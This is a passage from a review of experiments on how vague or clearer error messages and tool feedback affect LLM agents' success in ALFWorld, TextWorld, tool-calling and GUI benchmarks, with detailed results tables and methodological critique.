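Uninformative messages are particularly hard to classify. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) sometimes could not tell whether to blame a reasoning error or an uninformative reply from a tool, and discussed these cases until they agreed. The towel episode involved both. The agent chose the wrong object on its own, and a vague reply then made the mistake harder to correct. Under the rule in *Aegis*, which labels only the first error, the vague reply would probably not be counted.

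### What a transcript cannot establish

Even if all readers agree on the cause, they could be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Agents failing for other reasons will issue more bad commands and therefore receive more unhelpful replies. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how common a behaviour is in both successful and failed runs, and making causal claims only with an experiment or something close to one.

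*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* argues that false memories helped to recreate the failure in the towel episode after the fourth rollback. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because the agent had also picked up the towel at the start of its first attempt, when it had no such memories. It may simply have preferred the towel both times. To find out, researchers would have to return to the same point, delete the memory entries about the cloth, and see what the agent did.

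Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose this kind of test as a general standard, in which a researcher saves the state partway through a run, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets it continue. To test the ambiguous message, a researcher could stop the run just after the agent fails to take the cloth, replace "Nothing happens." with a statement that the agent is already holding the towel, and compare the results with those from the original message.

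The saved state has to be complete for the comparison to work. In a test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, tools failed at random 20% of the time. Runs restarted from apparently identical copies differed from the original in 20 of 24 cases because the copies did not record the position of the random-number generator. When the researchers also restored that position, all 24 matched. Ordinary ALFWorld has no random failures, so its state is easier to reproduce, but a language model's choices can still vary between runs. A researcher would need to run each message many times from the same point before attributing a difference in success to the wording.

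## Experiments that rewrite the messages in ALFWorld and other benchmarks

The most direct way to test whether vague messages cause failures is to change the messages and keep the game the same. Liu and colleagues first tried changing a single sentence. They then built ALIGN, a system that writes clearer interfaces automatically, and used it to change messages on a large scale.

### One sentence in place of "Nothing happens."

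The agent in this pilot experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that read the instructions and produced one command at a time. Whenever it tried to examine a receptacle and the game answered "Nothing happens.", the researchers replaced that answer with "You need to first go to receptacle before you can examine it." They changed nothing else. The success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.3%, or from 18 to 42 of the 134 unseen games.

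If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 8 to 28 percentage points. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to the choice of test games, but its size is uncertain. The interval doesn't account for other sources of error. The pilot tested one model with one prompt and one new sentence, at temperature zero (where the model always picks its most probable next word). Another model or wording could have given quite a different result.

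The agent's instructions may also have made the rule harder to guess. According to the prompt that Liu and colleagues publish for this type of agent, one action may contain several physical steps, such as "walking to the sink, turning a knob", and the agent needs to supply only the high-level action. An agent that took this literally would expect to be able to examine a cabinet from across the room. The prompt's two sample commands, `take apple from table` and `go to kitchen`, would fail too, since ALFWorld requires numbered objects and a kitchen is not a receptacle. So the new sentence probably corrected a false impression as well as supplying missing information. It would presumably have helped less if the prompt had described walking correctly.

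### How ALIGN finds and fixes vague messages

ALIGN automates what the researchers did by hand in the pilot. It works in rounds:

1. The agent plays three training games of each of the six task types, and ALIGN keeps the transcripts of the games it fails.
2. A language model called the Analyzer (GPT-4.1) reads these transcripts and looks for *misalignments*, meaning cases where the agent expected one thing, the game's rules required another, and the reply did not make the difference clear. For each one it writes down what the agent was trying to do, which rule applied, and what reply would have been sufficient.
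3. The Analyzer tests its idea in the simulator. It can carry out an action, swap the reply for the one it has proposed, and ask the real agent what it would do next.
4. A second component, the Optimizer, writes code to deal with the confirmed misalignments, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. It then tries the code out in the simulator and revises it until the problem is gone.
5. The agent plays new training games through the new interface, and its remaining failures start the next round.

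The process stops after eight rounds, or earlier if the agent no longer fails or the Analyzer finds nothing new. The agent then plays the test games with the interface fixed.

The finished interface consists of two Python functions. *InferRules* produces a statement of the game's rules, which is added to the agent's instructions at the start. During play, *WrapStep* passes each of the agent's commands to the game and rewrites the game's reply where necessary. Neither function calls a language model, so they take almost no compute to run once ALIGN has written them.

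The test in step 3 resembles the one Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend for finding the cause of a failure, but it checks only the agent's next command, not whether the agent goes on to win. The test proved essential. When Liu and colleagues removed the simulator tests and had the models pick the best of six candidates instead, success rose from 13% to 22–24% after one round but fell to 0–1.5% over the next two, which suggests that a badly written interface can do more harm than a vague one.

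The method also had more help on ALFWorld than the paper's main text suggests. The text says that the Analyzer needs no correct solutions, but the Analyzer's published ALFWorld prompt includes a "gold" sequence of actions and observations for the game under review. These solutions come from training games, so they reveal nothing about the test set. But they make it easier to see which rule the agent broke, and a designer working on a new environment might not have them.

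WrapStep is mostly, but perhaps not entirely, a rewrite of the messages. Liu and colleagues checked all 87 places where their 20 final interfaces send a command to an environment. In 65 of them the interface passes on the agent's command unchanged, and in five it tidies the wording without changing the verb or the target. In the other 17 it adds read-only checks or navigation steps, which the audit counts together. A read-only check only gathers information for the message, but a navigation step carries out some of the agent's movement for it. To the extent that the ALFWorld interfaces add navigation steps, some of the gain comes from an easier task.

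### Results with five kinds of agent

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five agent designs. The "vanilla" agent outputs only its next action. ReAct writes a thought before acting, Self-Consistency samples several answers and takes a majority vote, Self-Refine criticises and revises its own answers, and the planning agent first divides the task into parts. The table gives their success rates on the 134 ALFWorld games. The two middle columns come from an ablation, in which the researchers removed one of the two functions from the finished interface.

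| Agent | Original interface | Opening rules only | Rewritten messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 13.4% | 26.9% | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| ReAct | 19.4% | 45.5% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Self-Consistency | 11.9% | 23.1% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Self-Refine | 3.7% | 6.0% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| Planning | 9.7% | 26.1% | 42.5% | 53.0% |
| Average | 11.6% | 25.5% | 50.6% | 57.3% |

The full interface produced an average gain of 45.7 percentage points, most of which depended on the messages. Removing WrapStep reduced the gain by 31.8 points, while removing InferRules reduced it by only 6.7. Added alone to the original interface, the opening rules produced a gain of 13.9 points and the rewritten messages a gain of 39.0. These sum to more than 45.7, so the benefits of the two functions partly overlap. The opening rules helped ReAct most, perhaps because an agent that writes out its reasoning has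 more chances to apply a rule it read earlier.

The transcripts suggest that the agents had been stuck in loops, as the step arithmetic for ALFWorld implied. Liu and colleagues measured the share of actions that were part of a run of two or more invalid ones. It averaged 80% with the original interface and 29% with ALIGN. With ALIGN, the vanilla agent also visited 5.4 different places per game instead of 3.4, and the Self-Refine agent, which had typically barely left its first location, visited 4.6 instead of 1.0.

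The gains in the other three benchmarks were much smaller, averaging 10.1 points in ScienceWorld, 6.6 in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 6.4 in M³ToolEval, where agents must combine several tools. The M³ToolEval percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 tasks, which would make the average gain there between four and five tasks. WebShop had 50 test tasks. For a single agent, changes of this size could easily be noise.

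The rewritten messages mattered more than the opening rules in some benchmarks but not in others. In ScienceWorld, as in ALFWorld, the agents lost more without the rewritten messages (WrapStep, 7.8 points) than without the opening rules (InferRules, 2.1). In WebShop, they lost an average of 7.0 points without the rules and 0.4 without the rewritten messages, and the ReAct agent did better without the rewriting. In M³ToolEval, the two losses were similar, at 3.1 and 2.2 points. Rewriting messages had a very large effect in ALFWorld, where one two-word reply covers nearly every mistake, but it would be wrong to assume the same effect in an environment with more specific replies.

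### Other ways to help the same agent

Liu and colleagues also gave the vanilla agent three more familiar kinds of help, each with the same 7B model.

| Help given | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 44.8% |
| A list of all valid actions at every turn | 44.0% |
| An interface made by PhD students | 47.0% |
| ALIGN's interface | 60.4% |

The students designed their interface after reading transcripts and playing the game themselves. It walked the agent to the right place, corrected `put` to `move`, checked object labels, and listed the possible actions after an invalid one. It therefore did more of the agent's work than ALIGN's messages did, yet the agent scored 13 points lower with it. This compares ALIGN with only one hand-made interface, and a different team might have built a better one.

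The result for worked examples matters more for judging published scores. The examples, which came from the original ReAct study, left every "Nothing happens." in place but still closed two-thirds of the gap between 13.4% and 60.4%, presumably because a few successful games show the agent that it must walk to a cabinet before opening it. The researchers did not combine the examples with ALIGN, so the vanilla agent's 47-point gain applies to an agent with no examples and a somewhat misleading prompt. The gain for an agent that starts with examples is unknown and could be well under half as large.

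### Which models gain

If vague messages mainly hurt agents that don't know the rules, models that already know the rules should gain least from rewritten messages. The results partly support this. The next table shows single ALFWorld runs for other models, with the vanilla agent except where noted.

| Model | Original interface | With ALIGN | Change in games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.4% | 64.9% | +49 |
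| GPT-4.1 | 73.9% | 93.3% | +26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 47.8% | +43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld, vanilla prompt | 35.0% | 56.0% | +28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld, its training prompt | 89.6% | 92.5% | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.5% | 52.2% | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 14.2% | +12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 43.3% | −13 |

The trained Qwen2.5-7B had learned ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding as it practises a task. In the set-up it was trained in, it gained only four games, a difference small enough to be chance. Its success rate fell by more than half when the researchers moved it to the vanilla prompt, and ALIGN recovered some of the loss. What the model had learned was evidently tied to a particular prompt, so whether a model "knows the rules" can depend on the prompt it is given.

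Most of GPT-4.1's gain came from heating games. It won 3 of the 23 with the original messages and 18 with ALIGN, which accounts for 15 of the 26 extra wins. It won all 17 two-object games either way, so it had no trouble with the one-object limit that stopped the small agent with the CDs. ALIGN seems to have helped mainly by conveying one or two rules about heating that GPT-4.1 was not working out from "Nothing happens." The model could work out these rules in a more elaborate agent with planning, self-criticism and memory, where it won 16 of the heating games and 86.6% of all games with the original messages.

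The Llama results fit the theory less well. Averaged over all five agent designs, the gain was 6.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 17.5 for Qwen2.5-14B. The larger Llama model won 13 fewer games as a vanilla agent but 24 more as a planning agent. In WebShop, the smaller one's score with Self-Consistency fell from 29.8 to 15.8 points. All of these models used interfaces that ALIGN had generated from the failures of Qwen2.5-7B, which may not suit them well. For example, Liu and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B tends to write `use desklamp 1 on X` where the older Qwen model writes `use desklamp 1`, and the interface recognises only the second form. An interface that fails to recognise a command may give the wrong explanation for it, or none at all.

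These models also fail for different reasons. A model that loses track of the task will keep losing games even when the messages are clear. The Llama 3.1 8B agents still failed at least 84% of games with ALIGN, so most of their failures must have had another cause or needed a different interface to fix.

### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have tested the frontier models of 2026 on a version of ALFWorld in which only the messages were rewritten. The closest evidence comes from systems that change much more of the interface.

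Xu, Wen and Li (2026) built one such system, Life-Harness, in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*. It states the environment's rules at the start, supplies advice drawn from earlier games, blocks invalid commands, and checks for loops. On 109 ALFWorld test games, it raised the success rate of GPT 5.5 from 93.6% to 95.4% (two more games) and that of Opus 4.8 from 97.2% to 98.1% (one more game), and left Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.3%. It raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 16.5% to 88.1%.

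Much of this help goes beyond explanation. The part that watches for loops also proposes specific next actions and can force the final placement when the agent is holding the right object in the right place. Removing that part dropped the small model's score to about 12%, while removing any one of the other three made almost no difference. The frontier models had only three to seven failures left to fix, so they hardly improved even with this help, and clearer wording could have added at most a few points to their scores.

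Set-up still seems to matter for some recent models. In *HarnessX*, the Darwin Agent Team (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to revise an agent's prompts, tools, memory and control code over several rounds. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 rose from 76.9% to 97.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 83.6% to 94.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 97.0%. These figures are generous because each game counted as won if either of two attempts succeeded, the final score is from the best round, and the researchers tested on the same games they had used for tuning. The starting scores are more informative here. GPT-5.4 lost nearly a quarter of the games despite two attempts at each, so a fairly recent model can still do poorly in ALFWorld under a plain set-up. These totals don't show how many of those losses involved a vague message.

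The best evidence on how wording itself affects the newest models comes from outside ALFWorld. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that require calls to software tools. They made a call fail, saved the state, and let the agent continue from that point with different error messages. When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, no message changed the recovery rate by more than four points compared with a bare failure notice. When the agent's login had expired, which it could not see from its own call, a message naming the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%.

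ALFWorld is somewhere between these two cases, because an agent can explain a failure from its record only if it knows the rule. Strong models mostly seem to know the rule or work it out quickly, so they should need the explanation less than Qwen2.5-7B did. This fits the small gains that Xu and colleagues found.

### Whether the new messages give away the answers

A sceptic could say that ALIGN raises scores by making the test easier. If the new messages included the mug's location, we could not learn anything about the old messages from a higher success rate.

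To check this, Liu and colleagues collected all 312 text strings that their 20 interfaces could show an agent and sorted them by whether they followed the mechanic-level limit, which rules out anything about the task's goal.

| Benchmark | Mechanic-level | Borderline | Task-specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 116 | 6 | 0 |
| WebShop | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ScienceWorld | 71 | 6 | 2 |
| M³ToolEval | 72 | 0 | 19 |

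The 21 strings in the last column contain real help with the task, such as a recipe for mixing paint, the order in which to use a set of decoding tools, or a verdict on whether an answer was correct. None of them is in ALFWorld, where the gains were largest. The six borderline ALFWorld strings encourage exploration in general terms, without naming any object in the task. The researchers were judging their own system, but they released the audit data, so others can check the labels.

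*SEAL* (2026), a system that adapts an agent's training environment along with the agent, sets a similar limit on hints. After a failed tool call, its hints may name a missing or unsupported argument, but they do not give the right value or the next correct call.

Liu and colleagues also found that, with ALIGN, between 50 and 79 ALFWorld games per agent design changed from failure to success, and only 1 to 7 changed from success to failure. The variety of the agents' actions stayed about the same, and the agents visited more places. The researchers conclude that ALIGN restored missing information and did not make the tasks easier.

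The counts of games gained and lost cannot support that conclusion. They show that the improvement is far too consistent to be chance, but messages that revealed the mug's location would also have produced many gains and few losses. The number of places visited is better evidence, because an agent told where to look would need to visit fewer. It is still not decisive, because any agent that escapes from a loop will visit more places than one that stays in it.

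On balance, the audit answers the simple form of the objection, because the agent in ALFWorld still had to find the object, choose the right appliance and carry out the steps in order. But a mechanic-level message can come very close to an instruction. Liu and colleagues write that WrapStep gives the agent the reason an action failed and never the next step, yet the sentence in their own pilot included an instruction to go to the receptacle first. Someone who considers discovering the environment's rules part of the test could fairly say that this sentence gives away part of the answer.

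### Removing ambiguity or teaching a rule

The pilot sentence identified the cause of this particular failure, which settled the ambiguity. It also stated a general rule about receptacles, which the agent could apply to every cabinet and drawer for the rest of the game. The higher score does not show which of these mattered. If the agent only needed the rule, the instructions were at least as much at fault as the reply.

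In the ablation, the opening rules alone (InferRules) raised the average success rate by 13.9 points and the rewritten messages alone (WrapStep) raised it by 39.0, so telling the agents the rules in advance was not enough for most of them. Perhaps a small model uses a rule better when it sees the rule just after a mistake. But InferRules and WrapStep contain different text, and the messages may cover rules that the opening statement leaves out. WrapStep can also repeat a rule each time the agent breaks it, while InferRules states it once.

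A third possibility is that the new sentence helped partly because it was different. An agent in a loop reads the same command and reply repeatedly, and a model that always picks its most probable next word may continue the pattern. Any change in the text might break it. BUTLER gained 15 points in unseen rooms from beam search, which varied its commands without giving it any information about why they failed. The pilot's gain was 18 points. The two agents are too different for a close comparison, but a gain of roughly this size is possible without any new information.

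A few extra conditions in the pilot would have distinguished between these explanations. The replies in the second and third rows below are about as long as the sentence in the pilot.

| Opening instructions | Reply to a failed `examine` | What it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "Nothing happens." | The baseline |
| Unchanged | "The command you entered had no effect on anything in the room." | A change of wording, with no new information |
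| Unchanged | "You are standing at the desk, which is some distance from cabinet 3." | The cause of the failure, without the rule |
| The pilot sentence added | "Nothing happens." | The rule, without the cause |
| Unchanged | The pilot sentence | All of these together |

The separation would be imperfect, because a capable agent could infer the rule from the third reply, and an agent that had read the rule in its instructions could often work out the cause from "Nothing happens." Still, if the second condition did nearly as well as the last, the pilot's result would mainly be about loops. If the fourth condition did nearly as well as the last, designers could fix the problem with one line in the prompt, without changing the environment.

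Experiments in other environments have included controls of this kind. In the login failures that Xu and Wu studied, naming the cause raised the recovery rate by 21 points over the generic notice "Operation failed," and adding a correct next step raised it by only two more. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result in a text game. Feedback that left out the permitted alternatives did about as well as the raw error message, and adding those alternatives raised success by 36 to 40 points. Because the kind of information that helped differs so much between settings, neither result can substitute for testing the missing conditions in ALFWorld.

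Researchers could also switch the reply back to "Nothing happens." halfway through the game to test whether the agent has learned a rule. An agent that learned from the new sentence that it must walk to a receptacle first should keep doing so, but the old mistakes should return if the sentence only explained one failure.

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, made similar changes to the feedback during training. They trained small Qwen3 models in ScienceWorld and a tool-calling benchmark with feedback that sometimes suggested valid actions, reported progress or gave fuller results, then tested them with the ordinary feedback. Across six combinations of model and training method, these models scored an average of 2.8 points higher than models trained only with ordinary feedback, so some of what they learned lasted after the help was removed. ALIGN does not change the model's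 weights, so anything its agents learn from a message lasts only until the end of the game. However, one of the models trained with the extra help fell from 41% to 34% on requests that left out necessary information, possibly because it had come to rely on the environment for guidance.

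## Experiments that vary what an error message contains

The ALFWorld results don't show which part of ALIGN's clearer messages helps agents. Several researchers have studied this question in other environments by changing one part of the feedback at a time while keeping the task and model fixed.

One of the first comparisons came in 2022 from Raman, Cohen and colleagues, in *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*. They used a GPT-3 model to plan household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home where actions have preconditions, as in ALFWorld. They compared three error messages for a failed step: one reporting only that the task had failed, one naming the action and the object, and one also giving the reason, such as having no free hand. Human judges rated 30.1%, 30.4% and 41.8% of the plans correct, so the reason seemed to be what mattered. But when the researchers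 repeated the comparison in *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) with 100 tasks instead of 88 and new judges, the figures were 41.1%, 42.2% and 42.6%. On a real one-armed robot, adding the reason raised the figure from 20.0% to 31.7%, although this test covered only 12 combinations of task and room.

### Four messages for one failure

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* makes a finer comparison, using text games generated with TextWorld. The model writes a plan of up to four commands, and a validator runs the plan from the start of the game. If the validator reaches an inadmissible command, it stops and returns feedback, and the model writes a new plan. The model has four attempts in all. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama 3.1 8B each played 50 games with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal.

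In one game, the plan was `go east`, `open chest`, `take spork`. The chest in the next room was already open, so the second command failed. The table shows the feedback for this failure under each of the four conditions. Every condition also gives the model its rejected plan.

| Kind of feedback | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." |
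| Location and observation | A record in JSON, a data format with named fields, containing the label `textworld.action_invalid`, the position of the failed command, and the observed value `open chest` |
| Full information in prose | Sentences giving the position of the failed command, the observed value `open chest`, and the expected values, a list of 12 commands from `close type 4 chest` to `take spork from type 4 chest` |
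| Full information in JSON | The JSON record from the second row, with an extra field containing the same 12 commands |

After reading the full JSON record, the model wrote a new plan that won the game: `go east`, `examine type 4 chest`, `take spork from type 4 chest`.

The next table gives the number of games won out of 50. The "first plan" columns count games that the model won before it received any feedback.

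| Kind of feedback | Qwen, first plan | Qwen, total | Llama, first plan | Llama, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and observation | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Full information in prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| Full information in JSON | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

The list of admissible commands accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With the full JSON record, Qwen's win rate was 44 percentage points higher than with the raw error (95% interval 28 to 60), and Llama's was 42 points higher (28 to 56). The format had little effect on wins. Qwen won one more game with JSON than with prose, and Llama won the same number with both. JSON did reduce the number of calls, from 147 to 130 for Qwen and from 161 to 149 for Llama.

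Adding the location and the observed value to the error message barely helped. Qwen won four more games with these details than with the raw error, but it was already three ahead on the first plan. Llama won one more game overall, after being two ahead on the first plan.

This result does not show that explanations are unhelpful, because none of the four messages gave the cause of the failure, which was that the chest was already open. The raw error already gave the position of the failed command, and the model could look up that command in its rejected plan. The only real clarification was that the validator counts from zero, so "Command 1" means the second command. The experiment also did not test the list of commands without the other details.

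The failures with the raw error do not seem to come only from a model being stuck on its most probable answer. When Qwen chose its words with some randomness in 20 of the games, it won 5 or 6 per run with the raw error and 14 to 16 with the full JSON record. Raising the number of attempts from four to eight did not help with the raw error either. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2 under both limits. With the full record, Llama's wins rose from 9 with four attempts to 11 with six.

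### How much of the answer the list contains

In the example, the model's first plan ended with `take spork`, so it had already identified the object it needed. It lacked an accurate picture of the room and probably the exact wording of the command. The list supplied both, and one of its 12 entries was the winning move, so the model only had to find the entry that mentioned a spork.

A model that ignored the goal and worked through the list could also have done well. After `go east`, a plan has room for three more commands, so three retries could cover nine of the 12 entries. If the winning command is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, and no command interferes with another, this blind search succeeds 75% of the time. The real models did worse. Of the games they had not won with their first plan, Qwen won 63% with the prose list and 66% with the JSON list, and Llama won 52% and 51%.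 With the raw error, Qwen won 14% and Llama won 5%.

The calculation is generous, because it applies only when the first command is right and the winning command is on the list. The validator returns at most the first 12 admissible commands, in the game's own order, so it can omit the one the model needs. A failure on the first command is also harder to repair, since the list then contains only commands for the starting room. But even as a rough guide, the calculation shows that a two-step game is close to the best case for this kind of feedback. Picking a valid command after a failure is little evidence that the model understood why its earlier command failed.

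A list of valid actions excludes impossible ones, but in a longer task it still leaves many possible routes. In ALFWorld, where much of the work is searching, these lists helped the small agent less than ALIGN's messages did.

The lists in the TextWorld experiment almost eliminated invalid commands. With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 50 games and 41 of Llama's ended on an invalid command. With the full information in prose, only 2 of Qwen's and 4 of Llama's did. Qwen still lost 15 games and Llama 21, so most of the remaining losses came from plans that the game accepted but that did not reach the goal.

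### Next steps that the agent can and cannot take

Some error messages recommend a next step instead of listing commands for the agent to choose from. In Xu and Wu's tool-calling experiment, recommending a step made little difference to recovery after an expired login but a much larger difference after two other faults. The table gives the share of tasks recovered, averaged over five OpenAI models.

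| Fault | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a general next step | Cause and the tool to call | Cause and a step the agent cannot take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% | 8% |

For the missing permission, the general step was "Please re-authorize to continue." Agents recovered almost twice as often when the message named the login tool. For the rate limit, the general step was "Wait before retrying." These agents could only call tools and had no clock, and most ended their turn. When the message gave a wait time of a few seconds and named the call to repeat, they usually repeated it and succeeded.

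Telling agents that they had reached a rate limit reduced recovery from 59% to 5%. The test did not enforce a waiting time, so an agent could succeed by immediately repeating its call. Agents often did this after the uninformative notice, but stopped when told about the limit. Xu and Wu point out that, under web standards, a client should also stop when it receives this error. The clearer message lowered the score because it gave agents good reason not to retry immediately, while the test rewarded them for doing so.

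Advice that an agent cannot follow can also be worse than no advice. In the last column of the table, the message for an expired login told the agent to run a terminal command, although the agent had no terminal. It could still have used the login tool, as most agents did when the message gave only the cause. With the advice, GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell from 76% to 58%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra's from 75% to 6%. In 48 of its 68 failed runs, Astra left the repair to the user in its final message.

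Such advice is common because people often write error messages for human developers. Xu and Wu examined 150 popular servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They found 67 messages about login credentials that recommended a next step, and in 62 of them the step was a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. When a small model deleted the recommended steps from error messages before the agent read them, recovery from expired logins returned to 82%.

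### The same words in a different place

The position of a message in the conversation can matter as much as its content. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models on three kinds of tool failure. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the call after a fixable mistake, and stop and tell the user after a refusal that it cannot change.

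When the error stayed in the tool's reply, where software normally puts it, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary faults. The researchers then removed the failed call and its reply from the conversation and described the failure in a note attached to the user's message. With this change, the same five models almost always responded correctly to both temporary and fixable faults, even without added advice.

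With this change, Llama models often failed to stop when they should have. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly after 95% of unchangeable refusals in the original format, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and put an identical note after it in a new user message, the model stopped every time. Stronger wording did not fix the problem for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which did not stop in any of 60 cases when the note in the earlier message included "Do not call any tool again."

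The researchers then built this arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after a long task. The software inferred the type of failure from the error's text, and it attached the right advice to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A program given the type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the less effective position. Correct advice seems to have mattered more than good placement, but the two programs also differed in how many errors they covered, so the comparison is not exact.

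These results complicate any comparison between two wordings. If one message arrives as a tool's reply and the other as a user instruction, a difference in success may have nothing to do with what the messages contain.

### Information about what an action did

An error message may also leave unclear whether an action took effect. AFT-Bench (for "Agent-First Tooling"), a benchmark by Wang, measures the effect of interface features that resolve this kind of ambiguity. Each comparison holds the model, task, starting state and deliberate fault constant, and adds or removes one interface feature. The table gives the average results for Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

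| Feature of the interface | Outcome | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A way to resume an interrupted request | Successful recovery | +100 (100 to 100) |
| A lasting record of the request, for when the local one is lost | Successful recovery | +100 (100 to 100) |
| Protection against repeating an action | Duplicate actions | −56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Checks for outdated information and withdrawn permission | Unsafe actions | −50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
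| A check of the actual result | False claims about the outcome | −27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |

The intervals for the last three rows give the size of the reduction. In a separate comparison, agents that looked up tools as needed read about 4,000 fewer tokens than agents that received the full catalogue, and found the right tool just as reliably.

Each of the two 100-point effects means that the agent recovered with the feature and failed without it in all 72 pairs. An agent cannot continue an interrupted request if the interface provides no way to do so, so these tests mainly confirm that the feature was necessary. Protection against duplicates, like the idempotency keys described earlier, can also work without telling the agent anything. These features belong in a well-designed interface, but their effects are not evidence about the wording of messages.

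The check of the actual result is closer to a test of what a message contains. In these tasks, the tool's reply could indicate success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. The check gave the agent reliable evidence of the true state, which reduced false claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT. GPT could also use this evidence, but it already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these false claims without the check. When an action only partly succeeded and the reply overstated the result, checking improved the accuracy of the agents' final claims by an average of 51.9 points over 27 pairs.

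Protection against duplicates also helped GPT less than the other two models, but the effects on recovery were the same for all three. The comparison between models is tentative because it rests on only eight groups of tasks. Two of the findings on duplicate actions and permissions held up when Wang repeated the tests on a real database. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe ones, while the stronger interfaces produced none.

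*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that work from images also need text to know what an action did. The tests used a sliding-block puzzle, a puzzle with equations made of matchsticks, and two kinds of maze. After each action the model normally receives a new image and a short text, which reports, for example, that it has hit a wall. Removing the text lowered the average success of all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models relied on the text even though a person could see from two identical images that a move had failed. The text covered both badly formatted commands and moves that broke the rules of the puzzle, so the comparison does not show how much each kind of feedback helped.

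### Fewer invalid actions, but not always more completed tasks

Better feedback can help an agent correct an invalid action without helping it much with its task. The clearest example comes from *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The study ran Qwen3.8 Flash Next on 55 tasks with 126 versions of the software that connects the model to the desktop.

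After an invalid response, the standard version of this software resent the same request without explanation, and after three invalid responses it ended the task with a score of zero. In one task, the model had to insert an audio file into a presentation. It wrote each click coordinate as a list instead of the whole number the interface required, made the same kind of mistake three times, and failed before taking any action. In a separate run, the software returned the rejected response with a message describing the error. The model's first click was again invalid, but it corrected the click on its next attempt and finished the task.

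When the model's first response was invalid, it produced a valid one within three attempts in 98.7% of cases with these validation messages. It would presumably have made some of these corrections on a retry without them. Of the runs with at least one correction, 54.3% received full credit, 7.8% received partial credit, and 37.9% scored zero.

In the direct comparisons Zhao and colleagues could make, the messages raised the average score by only 1.5 points when the model saw one screenshot at a time, 2.6 points with five, and 4.4 points with ten. The first gain is well within normal variation, since three runs without the messages scored from 70.5 to 83.0. With five or ten screenshots, the run with messages scored higher than every run without them.

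These three comparisons probably understate how much validation messages can help, because they all used an interface style that suits this model. In an earlier test without the messages, repeated format errors ended only 2 of 55 tasks with that style, but 20 of 55 with the style that caused trouble in the audio task. Messages about format errors could prevent many more failures with the second style, but the study does not report comparable scores with and without them for that style.

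Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, found a more extreme gap between valid actions and success. They gave a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, eight software-diagnosis tasks under three conditions. The first described the model's tools in ordinary prose. The second gave the same information as a schema, which formally specifies the fields and values each tool accepts. The third used the schema and also returned a structured message identifying the faulty field after each invalid call.

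| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and structured messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that did not advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema prevented some format errors, but the model then made more calls that were valid but useless. Adding structured messages to the schema improved none of these measures. Because the model never completed a task, even with 12 steps, the experiment cannot show whether the messages would help a model that could do the tasks. Sigdel and Baral also planned to compare a generic error, a message naming the field and the expected type, and a full message with the allowed values. That comparison would have tested message content more directly, but they report no results for it.

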